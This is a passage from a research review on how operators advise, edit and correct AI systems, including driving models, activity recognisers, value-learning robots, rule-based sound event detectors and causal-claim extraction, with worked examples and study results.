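Kim and colleagues were more interested in lasting advice, such as the rule "if the road is wet, slow down". The translator learned these rules from more than 77 hours of dashcam video, not from users. Online workers had described over 26,000 actions in the video and explained each one from a driving instructor's point of view. To add a rule, a developer would have to collect examples of it and retrain the translator, but not the controller. Even then, the car might not follow the rule every time, because it would be a statistical tendency. The researchers suggest that the model could also learn rules during use, but they did not try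 this. The team's later article, *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars* (2021), uses the same videos.

Training on these rules brought the model closer to human driving. The researchers measured the average distance between the model's predicted path and the path the human driver took. For a comparable model without the rules, the median distance was 1.35 metres. Adding the rules reduced it to 0.81 metres, and the new image encoder reduced it further to 0.65. The rules helped much less when the model was not given the car's current speed (2.28 metres without them and 2.14 with them). All of these tests used recorded video, so a bad prediction could not change what the camera showed next.

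To test momentary advice, the researchers moved the model into a driving simulator, where it failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often when they told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Because the advice contained the fact the car needed, the test shows that the controller acts on a correct observation, not that the model got better at recognising lights in the rain. The researchers report no trials with wrong advice, though the car may also drive through a red light if someone tells it the light is green.

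Turek's conclusion that advice raised trust much more than explanations did comes from a small study. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people online and split them into two groups of ten. One group saw only how the car behaved. The other saw the car with heat maps and written explanations, and also saw it before and after it received advice. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Explanations raised it slightly and advice raised it more. The researchers call the increase from advice significant but give no statistical test.

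The participants did not have to think of any advice, because the researchers supplied it. They saw a car make a mistake, receive one sentence of advice and then drive better, so it is not surprising that they trusted it more afterwards. A passenger who had to watch the road for lights the car missed, and find the right words in time, might not come to trust it more.

### Keeping advice as a rule

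Storing users' advice can spare them from repeating it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), simulated users advised learning agents either one situation at a time or through rules that the agents kept. On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, agents given rules did about as well as the others and needed considerably less interaction. In a simple self-driving task, both forms of advice worked better than none, and neither was clearly better than the other. Because the users were simulated, it remains uncertain whether people would write rules that work as well.

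*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) builds traffic rules into the training of a modern driving model. A separate network extracts facts from the scene, such as whether a light is red. A checker then uses these facts, the car's state and a proposed action to mark each rule as satisfied, violated or inactive. Training rewards the model for satisfying the rules that apply and for staying close to what expert drivers did.

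These rules are explicit, unlike the Berkeley translator's, so a person can find a wrong one and rewrite it, but the car will not drive differently until a developer retrains it. The method also depends on the network that extracts the facts, which does not change during training, and rewriting a rule cannot correct that network's errors. If the network misses a red light in heavy rain, the checker marks the rule about red lights as inactive, and the driving model gets no penalty for running the light.

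### An activity recogniser that users can edit

The Dallas team wanted a recogniser that users could correct directly. The recogniser worked on video with accompanying text, including cooking scenes and recordings from a biology laboratory. Gunning and Aha describe it as based on "tractable probabilistic logic models", a family that includes decision trees and several related models.

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of facts. The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, since 30 yes-or-no facts already have more than a billion. A tractable model has a structure that makes it possible to answer a question without going through them all. The work this takes grows with the size of the model, which can be small enough to inspect.

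An invented model of a kitchen shows how this works. It divides video clips into those with a knife on the counter and those without one:

| | Knife on the counter (40% of clips) | No knife (60% of clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is cutting food | 90% | 10% |
| A chopping board is in view | 70% | 20% |

For simplicity, suppose that within each column the two facts are independent. In a new clip, a chopping board is in view but a cook is blocking the counter, so nobody can tell whether there is a knife. The chance that someone is cutting is

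(0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.264 / 0.40 = 66%

The same calculation explains the answer. Of the 0.264 in the numerator, 0.252 comes from the column with a knife. The model infers that there is probably a knife behind the cook, and it assumes that a knife nearly always means cutting. This explanation is faithful because the answer depends only on these numbers.

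Now suppose the user knows this kitchen and has seen that the cooks leave knives on the counter all day. The 90% is a learned error, perhaps because the cooks in the training videos put their knives away after use. The user changes it to 50%, and the answer for the new clip falls from 66% to 38%. If the system reports an activity whenever its chance is above 50%, it will no longer report cutting in this clip or in any other where a board is in view and the counter is hidden. The correction has generalised to clips the user never looked at, with the side effect that the system will miss real cutting in some of them.

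The Dallas interface displayed the model with several related explanations. According to Gunning and Aha, users could explore and correct the model, suggest other explanations and add background knowledge. In the kitchen, for example, a user might add that a person who is cutting has a knife in one hand, which is a better clue than a knife on the counter. Such corrections last, and of the three systems, this one gives users the most direct access to what it has learned.

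Editing also has limits here, because the team combined its readable models with neural networks. If a network classifies a spoon as a knife, changing the 90% will not help. Gunning and Aha report demonstrations of the recogniser, but no results on whether users found the right numbers to change or whether the system made fewer mistakes afterwards.

### Scouts that learn a user's priorities

Operators sometimes disagree with what a system is trying to achieve. A robot may have every fact right and still spend an hour searching a building when its user wanted speed. Yuan, Gao and colleagues studied this problem with a scout exploration game in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). The user has several goals, and the robots do not know which matter most. They make proposals, which the user accepts or rejects, and use the responses to revise their estimate of the user's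 priorities. They also explain themselves, choosing each explanation by simulating what the user currently believes about them.

A common way to make such revisions is Bayes' rule. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) uses it in a related system, which keeps a probability for each set of priorities that the person might have and updates these after every choice:

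new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × chance of this choice if w is right

where w is a possible set of priorities and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. In an invented case, a robot considers it equally likely that its user cares most about speed or about thoroughness. It proposes a shortcut past a building that nobody has searched. It assumes that a user who wants speed would reject this 20% of the time, and a user who wants thoroughness 70% of the time. The user rejects it. The probability of thoroughness rises from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.10), or 78%. A second rejection of the same kind takes it to 92%.

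This works quickly because the robot has few possibilities to choose between, but for the same reason the robot is easy to mislead. The user may have rejected the shortcut because of a report of mines on that road. If the robot has no way to represent this reason, it will treat the rejection as evidence that the user values thoroughness and become more confident in a false conclusion. Li, Shi and colleagues note in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that research on this problem typically relies on goals that designers specify in advance. The user can then tell the robot how much each goal matters, but cannot add a missing one.

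Yuan's team measured how well the robots estimated the user's priorities and how well the user understood the priorities the robots were using. According to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), a page from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), the robots matched the user's priorities as early as a quarter of the way into the game. Users had an accurate picture of the robots' priorities about halfway through.

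For up to a quarter of the game, then, the robots could have the right priorities before their user knew it. During that time, the user might keep correcting robots that no longer need it, or refuse to let them act alone. Explanations can help to close this gap, but robots with the right priorities can still fail in a mission, for example by missing a mine. The game also had a true set of priorities to compare with the robots' estimate. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* implies this when it contrasts its own set-up, which has none. A real commander may not have settled on any priorities, or may change them during a mission.

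Learning a user's priorities doesn't always improve trust. In a user study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024), a robot that adapted to each person during the task gained trust when it had started without a good estimate of what people want. In the work's simulations, shared priorities mattered for trust when the overall risk of the task was high. This suggests that a force could get much of the benefit by giving its robots sensible priorities from the start, and that adaptation would help most where it can't.

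### Experiments on giving feedback

Participants in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) made corrections themselves, whereas those in the driving study were shown a correction that someone else had written. The 153 online workers looked at three rounds of 30 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. Roughly half of its mistakes were boxes around other things, and the rest were faces it had missed.

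One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The other group only marked each picture as right or wrong, and believed that their answers would go to the researchers. There was no learning system, and the researchers had drawn all the boxes beforehand so that everybody saw 18 mistakes in 90 pictures. In each group, the simulated system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

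The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, whether or not it had improved, although they noticed when it did. The differences were statistically significant but small. Which group a person was in accounted for about 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected people to trust a system that improved after their feedback and to resent one that didn't, because studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader who considers their suggestions and lose trust in one who ignores them.

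The two groups had differed both in what they did and in what they believed about it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. Some participants edited boxes without expecting the system to learn, while others only marked pictures right or wrong but expected it to learn. Two further experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had counted most. Depending on their group, people gave no feedback, corrected the classification, or also changed the list of words. Accuracy stayed at 80% in all three experiments.

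| Experiment | People | Task | Effect of giving more feedback on trust | Change in estimated accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Boxes around faces | Lower trust | Depended on the real change |
| 2026, first | 107 | Boxes around faces | None significant | Fell |
| 2026, second | 144 | Topics of texts | None significant | Rose |
| 2026, third | 94 | Topics of texts, in varied order | None significant | Rose |

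In the first of the new experiments, people who edited boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Believing that it was learning made no difference. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively right answer, but this experiment found no significant effect on trust. The experiment also isn't an independent repetition of the 2020 study, because two of its four groups are made up of people from that study. The evidence that feedback lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the original 153 participants.

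In the text experiments, people made a different mistake. They thought that the classifier was getting better when it had not changed. The researchers had tampered with it so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history book, a learned error that an operator ought to catch and that the list of words could reveal. Even people who gave no feedback thought the classifier was improving, although nobody had told them that it would learn. They may have grown used to its way of reasoning, and an operator who becomes comfortable with a flawed system in this way is a greater danger than one who becomes irritated with a good system.

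The second experiment showed everyone the passages in the same order, because Nourani and others had found that the order of a system's outputs can change people's opinion of it. The third varied the order, to rule out that one particular sequence had made the classifier seem to improve. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite separate work that Nourani and others published in 2020, which reports that people may rely too much on a system that initially seems more intelligent than it is. It also reports that experts in a subject are more likely than novices to check the outputs and base their reliance on the outputs' accuracy. The feedback experiments used online workers and students, not trained analysts.

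### Why advice raised trust and feedback lowered it

Honeycutt and colleagues think that the task explains the difference. A face is either in the box or not, so feedback on faces corrects obvious mistakes. Which five words best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so a person giving feedback may feel that they are shaping the system to match their own judgment. This fits other research they cite, in which people liked systems they could adjust to their preferences. The researchers concede, though, that they never varied subjectivity on its own. The text system also explained its answers, which the face detector did not, and this could account for the result.

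The Berkeley study is evidence against this theory. Trust rose in that study, even though whether a traffic light is red is as objective as whether a picture contains a face.

Visible improvement is another possible explanation, since the Berkeley participants saw the car do better after it took advice. But a third of the possible accuracy patterns in the 2020 experiment also involved improvement, and the people who saw those patterns noticed the improvement without becoming more trusting. If improvement matters, it may have to be immediate. The car responded to advice in the situation where it was given, whereas people using the face detector waited 45 seconds and then saw new pictures, which still contained mistakes. Nobody has compared quick and slow responses while keeping everything else the same.

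Effort seems the most likely explanation. Someone who has to redraw a box spends longer on the system's mistakes than on its successes and will probably remember them better. The Berkeley participants did none of this work. If so, the two results don't conflict, because one came from watching a correction succeed and the other from having to make corrections. There may also be little to explain, since one effect comes from ten people and the other was small and did not reach significance in the later experiment.

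In a fair test, some people would write the advice while others only watched, and the researchers would vary whether the system improved and how soon. Participants would also choose when to give feedback. In Honeycutt's experiments they had to respond to every output, but an operator would normally step in only when something looked wrong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review of research on matching AI systems to people's values, concludes that the effects of continuing interaction between people and autonomous agents are still poorly understood.

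### Trust and the number of errors

Most of these studies did not measure whether users' corrections led to fewer errors:

| System | What the person can change | How long the change lasts | Evidence of fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, momentary advice | One observation or command | Only while the advice applies | Fewer failures to stop, in a simulator |
| Berkeley, rules from training | The examples that the translator learns from | Until the next retraining | Paths closer to a human driver's, on recorded video |
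| Dallas recogniser | The model and its background knowledge | Lasting | None reported |
| UCLA scouts | The robots' estimate of the user's priorities | As the game continues | Better agreement on priorities; mission errors are a separate matter |
| Honeycutt's detector and classifier | Nothing, though some people believed otherwise | No change | None possible, because the researchers fixed the outputs in advance |

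Lower trust can still cause harm when a system is good. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off automatic alarms they distrusted, and accidents then increased. In their own 2020 experiment, people who corrected the system underestimated it, and operators in a unit that relies on them for corrections could abandon their system for the same reason. Regularly showing operators how many outputs were right, as well as how many they had to fix, might counteract this.

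The driving simulator is the only direct evidence in the table that a person's correction prevented failures, and the person had to know already that the light was red. A passenger watching the road closely enough to say so in time could also press the brake. Advice given in the moment is therefore most useful when the person knows about a problem well in advance, as when an operator learns from another source that a bridge is down. If a failure happens often and with little warning, the system has to be corrected before the car sets off.

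## Operator-written rules in the US–UK DAIS programme

One aim of the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS) was to develop systems that accept written rules. Such a rule stays in force until someone changes it, unlike a passenger's advice to Berkeley's car, which applied only in the moment. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) began the programme in 2016 with IBM and universities including Cardiff, UCLA and Imperial College London. It concentrated on coalition operations, in which soldiers may depend on an ally's cameras and software that they have never used.

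### Explainability and tellability

In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019), Preece and Cerutti identify two properties that people need in such a system. Explainability helps them decide how far to trust its outputs. Tellability lets them give the system new knowledge, which changes its models or stored facts. The researchers call this two-way exchange human-agent knowledge fusion. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers enhance AI critical to Soldier-machine teamwork* (2020) defines tellability as the quality with which information is delivered, which obscures the main point that the information goes from the person to the machine.

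In one of Preece and Cerutti's examples, cameras watch a public market and software detects a burst of "violent" movement. The system fetches sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting, and a person who knows the region recognises a harmless dance. Dismissing the alarm would be only an output correction. If the system were given a lasting rule that violent movement with rhythmic chanting is a dance, it would ignore later dances, and probably also a riot in which people chant.

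### Rules over neural event detectors

DAIS researchers divided the work of detection between two kinds of software. Neural networks recognise simple events, which are short and come from a single sensor, such as a gunshot or a siren. Logical rules then combine simple events into complex events, such as a shooting or a riot. DeepProbCEP, which Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *DeepProbCEP*, describe, processes sound in four steps:

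1. It cuts the recording into pieces one second long.
2. An existing program turns each piece into 128 numbers.
3. A small neural network uses these numbers to give a probability to each of ten sounds, including gunshots, sirens, jackhammers and street music.
4. Rules combine the probabilities over several seconds into the probability of a complex event.

The rules are in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities. An invented rule for a street microphone, in DeepProbCEP's notation, might read:

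```
happensAt(shooting, T) :-
    sequence([gunshot, gunshot], 5, T).
```

In words, a shooting happens at time T if there are two gunshots within five seconds, the second of them at T. Other sounds may come in between. Now suppose roadworks begin beside the microphone, and the network mistakes some blows of a jackhammer for gunshots. It gives these probabilities for the first three seconds of a recording:

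| Second | Gunshot | Jackhammer | Street music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The system calculates the chance of a shooting as 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If it raises an alarm above 50%, it does so here. The operator knows about the roadworks and adds a condition that there must be no jackhammer between the two shots:

```
happensAt(shooting, T) :-
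    sequence([gunshot, not(jackhammer), gunshot], 5, T).
```

The chance is now 0.8 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.9), or 5.6%, and the system reports nothing. Roig Vilamala and colleagues use the same kind of condition in a rule for detecting an overheating machine. If the temperature appears to jump from high to low and back within a few readings, the sensor is probably broken, so their revised rule requires that there be no low readings between the high ones.

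The microphone's new rule applies to every later recording and needs no retraining, but it may cause the system to miss real shots fired during the roadworks. Because ProbLog is a full programming language, an operator who foresees this could limit the condition to one microphone or to working hours, provided the system has this information.

Rules can also set separate conditions for the start and end of an event. In an example from *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), a shooting begins with repeated gunshots and ends when the microphones pick up sirens, on the assumption that the authorities have arrived.

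The rule and the simple events that satisfied it also explain the alarm, much as proofs and ranked rules do in DARPA's later ANSR and CLARA programmes. This explanation is faithful because the system calculates its answer from the same rule, but it does not cover why the network classified a sound as a gunshot.

### Training the network through the rules

To train the sound network in the usual way, someone would have to label every second of many recordings. With DeepProbCEP, a person labels only the complex events, such as when a shooting took place, and training works backwards through the rule to adjust the network.

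This is possible because the software converts each question about a complex event into a calculation made of additions and multiplications. In a three-second recording with street music in the middle, the first rule gives

P = g₁ × g₃

where g₁ and g₃ are the network's probabilities of a gunshot in the first and third seconds. Suppose that an untrained network gives 0.2 and 0.5, so P is 0.1, but the label states that there was a shooting. The error L falls as P rises, and its dependence on any weight w in the network is

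∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂P × (g₃ × ∂g₁/∂w + g₁ × ∂g₃/∂w)

Lowering L raises both gunshot probabilities, and training pushes harder on the first (by a factor of 0.5 against 0.2). Over many recordings, the network learns what a gunshot sounds like, even though nobody has labelled one.

The method depends on the rule being right. If the rule for a shooting wrongly required both a siren and a gunshot, it would train the network to detect sirens in recordings that contain only gunshots. Roig Vilamala and colleagues warn that wrong rules can make results worse than a purely neural system's. Correcting the rule afterwards would not correct the network, because its weights would still reflect training with the wrong rule.

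*Neuroplex*, developed at UCLA by Xing, Garcia and colleagues in 2020, trains a second neural network to imitate the user's rules, then uses it to train the network that recognises simple events. This is much faster than training with the rules directly, but nobody can guarantee that the imitation follows the rules in every situation. A user can change the rules for detection immediately, but must train a new imitation before using the new rules for further training. DeepProbCEP uses the same rules for both detection and training.

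### Learning a rule from examples

An operator may recognise a shooting on a recording without being able to write a rule for it. Inductive logic programming derives readable rules from examples. The user supplies cases with the right answers and specifies which conditions a rule may contain. The program then searches for a rule, usually a short one, that covers all the positive cases and none of the negative ones. The following cases are invented:

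| Recording | Sounds, in order | Shooting? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gunshot, gunshot, siren | Yes |
| 2 | Gunshot, dog bark, gunshot, siren | Yes |
| 3 | Street music, car horn | No |
| 4 | Gunshot, street music | No |

Suppose a rule can require either that a certain sound occurs or that one sound follows another. The rule "a gunshot occurs" fails because it also covers recording 4, which may be a lone firework. "A siren occurs" fits all four recordings, so the program learns that a siren means a shooting. This is the same kind of error as the truck detector's reliance on dark ground, but here anyone can see it by reading the rule. A reader can also see that the examples should include a siren without a shooting, such as a passing ambulance.

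If the operator adds the ambulance as a negative case, the siren rule no longer fits, but two slightly longer rules do. One requires a gunshot followed by another gunshot, and the other requires a gunshot followed by a siren. The second rule would delay every alarm until the police arrived. The operator can rule it out by adding a recording of a shooting before the police arrive, with two gunshots and no siren. The operator has then corrected the system twice without writing any logic, though someone had to read each rule critically and find a suitable recording.

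DAIS researchers connected FastLAS, a program that learns rules from examples, to their event detector. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) mentions a demonstration but gives no measurements, so it is unknown how many examples FastLAS needed or how good its rules were. Roig Vilamala and colleagues leave the harder problem of learning rules directly from raw sound or video for future work. A program that learns from a network's labels could produce a rule that fits the network's mistakes.

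### Trials against purely neural systems

In the main trials, the researchers shuffled short recordings of city sounds, or pictures of handwritten digits, into artificial sequences. A complex event, such as two sirens within five seconds, occurred whenever the latest item matched an earlier one within a fixed window. There were ten kinds of event, one for each digit or type of sound.

| Trial | Data | Training examples for the hybrid | Accuracy of the hybrid | Accuracy of purely neural systems |
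|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | City sounds | 750 in each of 10 rounds | 42–52% | 18–23% |
| 2021 | City sounds | 1,000 | 64–87% | Not tested |
| 2023 | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 96–99% | With 400,000 examples, lower than the hybrid can reach with 100 |

The ranges cover different window lengths. The 2020 trial compared the hybrid with a simple neural network that had no memory for sequences. The 2023 trial used stronger networks, including one designed for sequences, and the hybrid still outperformed them by a wide margin.

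Much of this advantage comes from the rules themselves. The researchers gave the hybrid the exact rule they had used to generate the data, whereas the neural systems had to discover it. This is a fair test of the value of a correct rule, but it does not show how well the hybrid would do with an analyst's rough idea of what usually precedes an ambush.

The training labels were also unusually informative. If the label is "two sevens", the latest digit must be a seven. Ten of the eleven possible labels identified the latest digit in this way, and the researchers used each label about equally often, so roughly 91% of the training labels identified it. A label such as "riot" contains far less information about any one sound.

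The 2021 result is weaker than it looks. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy of 87% for two-second windows and 64% for five-second windows. With ten equally common sounds in random order, there is no match 90% of the time in the shorter window and 66% in the longer one. If the test recordings kept this natural mix, as the 2023 article indicates for its own test data, a system that never reported a match would have scored slightly higher than the hybrid. The network did learn to recognise individual sounds, with an accuracy of 64–67%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

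The digit results are more convincing. The hybrid scored 99% in the shortest window and 96% in the longest, while a system that never reported anything would score about 90% in the shortest and only 23% in the longest.

In one experiment, DeepProbCEP detected complex events with 97.5% accuracy after training on 5,000 examples. The researchers then replaced every rule, widened the window from five digits to ten and required that no nine appear between the two digits of a pattern. Without retraining, the system detected the new events with 96.3% accuracy. This is good evidence that a rule can change the system's behaviour immediately and across many cases. However, the experiment used digits, 97.8% of which the network recognised correctly. The researchers did not repeat it with city sounds, where the network made mistakes about a third of the time.

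DAIS's *Adapting Artificial Intelligence Systems to Recognise New Patterns of Distributed Activity* claims that training was three to four times faster and used up to 100 times less labelled data. These figures are close to those Xing and colleagues give for Neuroplex. They should not be applied to DeepProbCEP, which appears in the same summary but processes training examples 15 to 25 times more slowly than Neuroplex.

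### Mislabelled training data

Training labels from a coalition ally may be wrong, and *Robust Complex Event Processing with Sparse Data Using a Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach* raises the possibility that a coalition member has manipulated them. Roig Vilamala and colleagues therefore tested their system with some labels deliberately corrupted. On city sounds, the system performed well when 20% of the labels were random but sometimes failed to learn at 40%. On digits, it tolerated far more random label noise.

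A targeted attack was harder to notice. The researchers changed the labels of one kind of event to those of another. As they changed more labels, the system's overall accuracy hardly fell, but it eventually missed nearly all of the targeted events. If an enemy did this to the label for gunshots, the system could miss nearly all gunshots while seeming to work normally, even though its rules were all correct. The researchers conclude that testers must check each kind of event individually.

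### What users saw and preferred

A DAIS study found that for images, sound and other sensor data, users preferred explanation by example, in which the system shows cases similar to the one in question. For text, they preferred LIME, which varies the input and marks the words that most influenced the answer.

Examples could help someone find an error in the network. If the network reports a gunshot and the most similar training recordings are of jackhammers, someone has probably mislabelled those recordings. But the reported result covers only which explanations people liked. Testing whether examples help people find errors would require a system with known faults, like the game-playing agent at Oregon State University.

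Barrett-Powell and colleagues built the Situational Understanding Explorer to bring explanations and event detection together. It shows sensors on a city map with the flag of the country that owns each one. Coloured circles mark events, from red for a strong belief that something significant is happening to blue for nothing significant. Red lines connect a complex event to the simple events behind it. The user can view a timeline or the logical reasoning. For a simple event such as a shooting on video, the platform shows a saliency map of the picture or sound. The researchers used it in two demonstrations with recordings from live military exercises, which were more realistic than shuffled digits, but they report no accuracy figures for either demonstration.

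### Who corrected the system

*Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020) describes Cogni-Sketch, the tool that comes closest to letting an operator write rules. The user drags symbols onto a canvas and connects them. To define the explosion of a homemade bomb, the user links an explosion and a siren, marks which sound starts the event and which ends it, and sets limits on time and place. The software then writes the ProbLog rule. The user doesn't need to learn a programming language, but still has to think of the right conditions.

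However, this tool is intended for a "system designer", who configures a system for the people who will make decisions with it. A system designer might work at a headquarters and could act faster than a distant contractor, but is not the analyst who watches the alarms. Preece and Cerutti also list six kinds of recipient for whom explanations in DAIS were meant, including the system's creators, the people who run it, those who act on its outputs and those whom the decisions affect.

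None of these publications reports an operator correcting the system under test. In the sound and digit trials, the researchers wrote the rules, changed them and generated the test data. Barrett-Powell and colleagues left experiments with people for later. Braines and colleagues planned two such experiments, one with online workers doing simple tasks and a smaller one with experts such as intelligence analysts. The second would have been more informative, because it could have shown whether analysts notice a bad rule, what they change and how many new errors they introduce. Roig Vilamala (2022), in *Combining neural networks with symbolic approaches to perform complex event processing on non-symbolic data*, says that users can adapt DeepProbCEP to many situations. The experiments support this for users who already know exactly which rule they want.

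### Errors that rules cannot repair

As with the Dallas recogniser, changing the readable part of the system does not correct the network's mistakes. Braines and colleagues connected a nightclub camera to a network trained on other researchers' general videos of human activities to recognise sports, among other things. The network kept reporting shot-putting and hammer-throwing. The person configuring the system could mark both activities as normal for this camera, so that the later stages would ignore them. But if a customer then threw a bar stool and the network labelled it a hammer throw, the system would ignore that too.

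The microphone beside the roadworks has the same problem. The operator's new condition worked because the network recognised the jackhammer in the second that mattered. If the network instead gives a 90% chance of a gunshot and a 10% chance of a jackhammer in all three seconds, the original rule reports a shooting with a probability of 89%, and the revised rule still reports one with 81%. No condition about jackhammers will help much when the network misclassifies them as gunshots. The operator could set the system to ignore gunshots from this microphone, but the microphone would then be useless for detecting shootings.

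A rule also can't refer to something the network has no label for. Xing and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to know when nurses move between patients without washing their hands. If the network can recognise washing and walking but not treating a patient, nobody can write the rule until a developer trains a network with the missing label.

A developer could repair the network by training it through the rules. An operator would mark which recordings contained real shootings and which contained only roadworks, and the developer would use these labels to retrain it. Retraining would be slow. With a window of five, DeepProbCEP processed about 13 training examples a second, so one pass through 2,500 examples took over three minutes. The researchers allowed up to 100 passes, or about five hours, though training often stops earlier. Braines and colleagues thought it unlikely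 that anyone could retrain a network in the time available during an operation, so their tool lets people work around the network's labels.

To adapt networks faster, researchers at Imperial College and IBM turned human knowledge into constraints that guide a network during training. DAIS's summary, *Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Systems for Human-Machine Federated Decision Making*, reports that existing networks could then adapt to new weather or lighting more quickly than by learning from data alone. The researchers tested this on images and structured data. These constraints can change a network's weights, whereas an operator's rule in DeepProbCEP does not unless someone retrains the network. However, the summary does not suggest that operators could apply the constraints themselves.

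### Readiness and later work

DAIS rated both lines of work at technology readiness level 3 to 4 on a scale that goes up to 9. Level 3 is a proof of concept, level 4 is a laboratory test of components, and level 9 is a system proven in operation. The event-detection software could run on small devices near the front line, and its components, DeepCEP and LiveEvents, are open source. A force that wanted to use them would still have had to build a complete system and test it with its own sensors and operators.

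After 2021, the published work continued mainly as academic research. The main DeepProbCEP article appeared in 2023. At UCLA, Han and Srivastava (2024) studied how to detect complex events as they happen, for example when someone uses the toilet and then eats without washing their hands. *NAROCE* (2025), which also has a UCLA author, still describes such events as difficult to detect from live sensors. The events are rare, the sensor data is noisy and labelling is expensive, so few realistic data sets exist for testing whether a rule works outside the laboratory.

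## Correcting causal claims that software read from documents

Software from DARPA's World Modelers programme extracted causal statements, such as "conflict increases migration", from reports and news stories and joined them into a model for an analyst. Each statement is stored in a database with the sentence it came from, so the analyst can compare the two and correct the statement if it is wrong. Nobody can make this kind of correction to a sound-recognition network that misclassifies a jackhammer as gunshots.

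According to DARPA's *World Modelers* page, the program aims to project security problems one to five years ahead, often for a single city or district, with weeks or hours of work instead of months or years. The first problem was food insecurity, and eight teams began in 2018 with shortages in South Sudan, according to the University of Pittsburgh's Swanson School of Engineering (2018).

### From a sentence to a model

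*Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi* (Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues, 2019) follows one sentence through three programs. The sentence states that a significant rise in conflict in South Sudan forced many families to flee in 2017.

1. Eidos, the reader, searches for words that signal a cause and finds "forced". It takes "conflict" as the cause and "families" as the effect, then uses the grammar of the sentence to extend each to a full phrase.
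2. Eidos marks the conflict as increased, and attaches the time and place.
3. It matches each phrase to a concept in a standard list. To do this, it represents every word as a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, averages these over the phrase, and picks the concept with the closest average. The two phrases become "conflict" and "human migration".
4. INDRA merges the statement with others that make the same claim and keeps every source sentence as evidence. It also links the statement to more general, more specific and contradictory ones.
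5. INDRA gives the merged statement a belief score.
6. Delphi draws an edge from "conflict" to "human migration" in a graph, and attaches real data to both concepts so that it can make forecasts.

The belief score starts from how often people found each Eidos rule to be right, and more evidence raises it. In a simple version where a rule is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a statement read from one sentence scores 60%, from two sentences 84% (1 − 0.4²), and from three 94%. The errors may not be independent, because a rule that misreads a stock phrase will misread it in every report. The score also estimates whether the software read the claim correctly, not whether the claim is true, so a falsehood that an adversary planted in ten news stories would score high.

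### Errors and the corrections available

*A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling* (Husain, Proulx and colleagues, 2021) describes CauseMos, the interface in which analysts worked with these statements. The interface shows concepts as points and causal claims as edges between them. An edge is blue if the two concepts rise and fall together, red if one falls as the other rises, and grey if the sign is ambiguous. A stronger colour means a higher belief score. Analysts can select an edge to see the sentences it came from, then open the original document.

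The examples in this table are invented, except for the labour supply error, which comes from Husain and colleagues' account of a fictional user:

| Error | How it arises | Example | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Eidos takes the effect for the cause | "Migration followed the fighting" becomes "migration increases conflict" | Discard the statement and draw an edge the other way |
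| Wrong sign | Eidos misses a word such as "lack" | "Lack of rain cut the harvest" becomes "rain reduces harvests" | Change the sign |
| Wrong concept | The closest match is a different concept | Statements about labour supply end up under food supply | Assign the right concept to all of them at once |
| Wrong place | Eidos favours the most populous place of that name | A report about a village counts towards a city | Discard the statement |

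Only sign errors are likely to produce a warning, and only when other statements disagree and turn the edge grey. A wrong concept can produce an ordinary blue edge, which the analyst has no reason to open unless the claim seems odd. The programme wanted analysts to explore subjects outside their expertise, where fewer claims would seem odd.

An analyst who disagrees with an edge can also set its sign directly. This is quicker than correcting the underlying statements, but it fixes only that edge in that model, so another analyst who uses the same statements will get the same error.

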